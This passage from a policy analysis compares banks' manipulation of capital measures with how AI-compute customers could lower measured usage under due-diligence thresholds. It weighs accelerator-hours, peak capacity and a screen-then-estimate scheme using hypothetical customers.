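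Something similar could happen with utilization. If each provider chose its own method of estimating operations, customers near a threshold would have a reason to prefer the provider whose method gave the lowest result. The recorded totals would then be too low even if every provider could defend its method. An error of 29%, the top of the range for banks, would reduce the lab's total to 1.19 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still above the threshold. But the same error would reduce the total for the example customer's H100 block from 1.26 × 10²⁵ to 8.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

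A default utilization set by the regulator would remove the choice of method, but customers could still choose whether to offer telemetry. Those whose real utilization is below the default would offer it as proof, and those above the default would not, so corrections would only lower the totals. To avoid this, a provider would also have to measure some of the customers that did not offer telemetry.

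### Counted measures and timing

Banks have also lowered measures that involve no estimate. Regulators score each of the world's largest banks on how much damage its failure would do, using 13 indicators that banks report as of year-end. A bank whose score reaches a higher band has to hold more capital. One indicator is the total face value of the derivatives contracts a bank has made privately with other parties, which anyone can add up from the contracts.

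*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) compared 70 large banks before and after these rules took effect in 2016. Banks close to the edge of a band began to shrink their derivatives at year-end significantly more than other banks did. The rules accounted for about half of the year-end drop, roughly €30 trillion or 5% of the world total, although derivatives make up less than 7% of a bank's score. The evidence for repos, a kind of short-term secured loan, was weaker. The Institute of International Finance, an industry group, disputes that there is robust evidence of such behavior (IIF, 2024).

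Regulators have responded by proposing to measure more often. The Basel Committee (2024), which sets the international rules, consulted on replacing year-end values with averages over the year. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposes annual averages for several indicators. Some evidence suggests that averaging helps. Naylor and colleagues cite research finding that EU banks, which could report one ratio from quarter-end positions, withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere that had to average daily positions.

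A provider should not measure capacity on a fixed date, because a customer could release its chips that morning and rent them again the next day. A true peak is much harder to lower, because the customer would have to stay below the threshold every day of the period. Accelerator-hours also include every day, but if they are totaled by calendar year, a customer can split a run across two years. If the lab started its 60-day run 30 days before the end of December, it would record 5.9 million hours in each year and stay below 7.0 million in both. A rolling total over the latest 12 months would count the whole run without changing the length of the period.

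The bank evidence therefore supports only part of the claim about counting. Counting makes a reading hard to misstate, but a customer can still change what the provider counts. Spend is also a counted measure, yet it is easier to lower than any telemetry-based estimate of operations, because the price on an invoice matters only to the two companies that agree on it. Accelerator-hours and peak capacity are hard to manipulate mainly because the customer needs the chips, and needs many at once to finish quickly.

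### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks estimated their own risk, but a cloud provider records its customer's usage, and the two usually have opposite interests in the number of billed hours. The comparison with banks fits better when the provider owns the AI laboratory or has invested in it. Even an independent provider has some reason to choose a low utilization figure, because it may want to spare a valuable customer a closer check.

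A default probability is also a forecast, so a supervisor may need years of data to show that it was too low. Behn and colleagues point out that supervisors did not see the interest rates that gave some indication of the real risk. Utilization describes work already done, and a provider with access to the chips can measure it within days. Estimates of operations should therefore be easier to correct than banks' estimates of risk, as long as someone takes the measurements.

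Banks could save capital on nearly every loan by estimating its risk low, so they always had an incentive to do so. A due diligence tier matters only to customers near its threshold, and entering it mostly means paperwork. The tier is therefore more like the bands for large banks than like the risk models, but with much less at stake. Customers would have a much stronger incentive to lower their measured use under an export control.

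### Either, both, or one after the other

A regulator could use more than one unit. According to Compliance Alliance, large US banks calculate two sets of capital ratios and must satisfy the more stringent. In March 2026, regulators proposed a single calculation that doesn't use banks' own models of credit risk (Orrick, 2026), partly to simplify the rules. A computing regulator that used two measures would also face the objection that they make the rules more complicated.

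The simplest combination puts a customer in the higher tier if it exceeds either of two thresholds. Accelerator-hours and peak capacity work well together because a customer lowers them in different ways. If the lab trains more slowly, its peak falls but its hours remain at 11.8 million. If it trains for 30 days with one provider and 30 with another, each provider records only 5.9 million hours but still a peak of 8,192 chips. Heim and colleagues recommend tracking both speed and total for this reason. The disadvantage is that the rule would also put the serving company in the higher tier, which exceeds 7.0 million hours by operating all year, even though its peak is below the threshold. If the regulator also lowered the peak threshold to the 758 H100s of the US remote-access rule, the university would move to the higher tier too.

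Requiring a customer to exceed both thresholds correctly catches the lab and the example customer and leaves out the other two, as they stand. But a customer could then avoid being caught by lowering only one reading, and it will choose whichever is easier to lower. The lab could do this by training for 152 days. Pairing hours with spend would be worse, because the example customer's credits would already keep it out.

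The third option is a simple screen followed by a closer estimate. The provider first uses the ledger to find every customer with at least 2.8 million H100-equivalent hours, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations at full speed, or with a peak above 3,250. It then measures utilization for those customers only.

| Customer | Hours or peak | Hours and peak | Screen, then estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | caught | caught | caught, at 1.68 × 10²⁵ |
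| Serving company | wrongly caught | left out | screened, then cleared at 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| University | left out | left out | not screened |
| Example customer | caught | caught | caught, at 1.62 × 10²⁵ |
| Lab training for 152 days | caught | missed | caught, at 1.68 × 10²⁵ |

Only the third method gives the right answer in every row, but two of its results are close to a limit. The university's hours are 6% below the screen's limit. If the provider calculated the ceiling from 8-bit speed, the university would go on to the second stage, which would clear it. The serving company would exceed 10²⁵ operations if its utilization were 16.1% instead of 15%. The provider should therefore also check whether the company's chips were running inference or training, although that check can also be wrong.

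The second stage also brings back the weakness of estimates. If the provider relied on the lab's own utilization figure and the lab reported 20%, the provider would calculate 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations and clear the lab. The latest Basel rules limit how far a bank can use its own models to reduce its required capital below the standard amount. A provider could likewise refuse to use any utilization figure below 30% without telemetry. The lab's total would then be at least 1.26 × 10²⁵. The serving company's total would be 1.87 × 10²⁵ until it shared its readings, which it would have good reason to do.

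The second stage should also cover any part of the customer's job that is missing from the provider's own records. If the lab spends 30 days with each of two providers, each provider would flag its peak but then measure only 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Each would clear the lab unless the provider asked where the rest of the training took place.

The screen would flag few customers, since Heim and colleagues expect few customers of any one provider to have enough computing power for a frontier model. It could also flag a lab long before the lab had performed 10²⁵ operations, because the provider would know the lab's peak from the contract and could take its first utilization readings within days.
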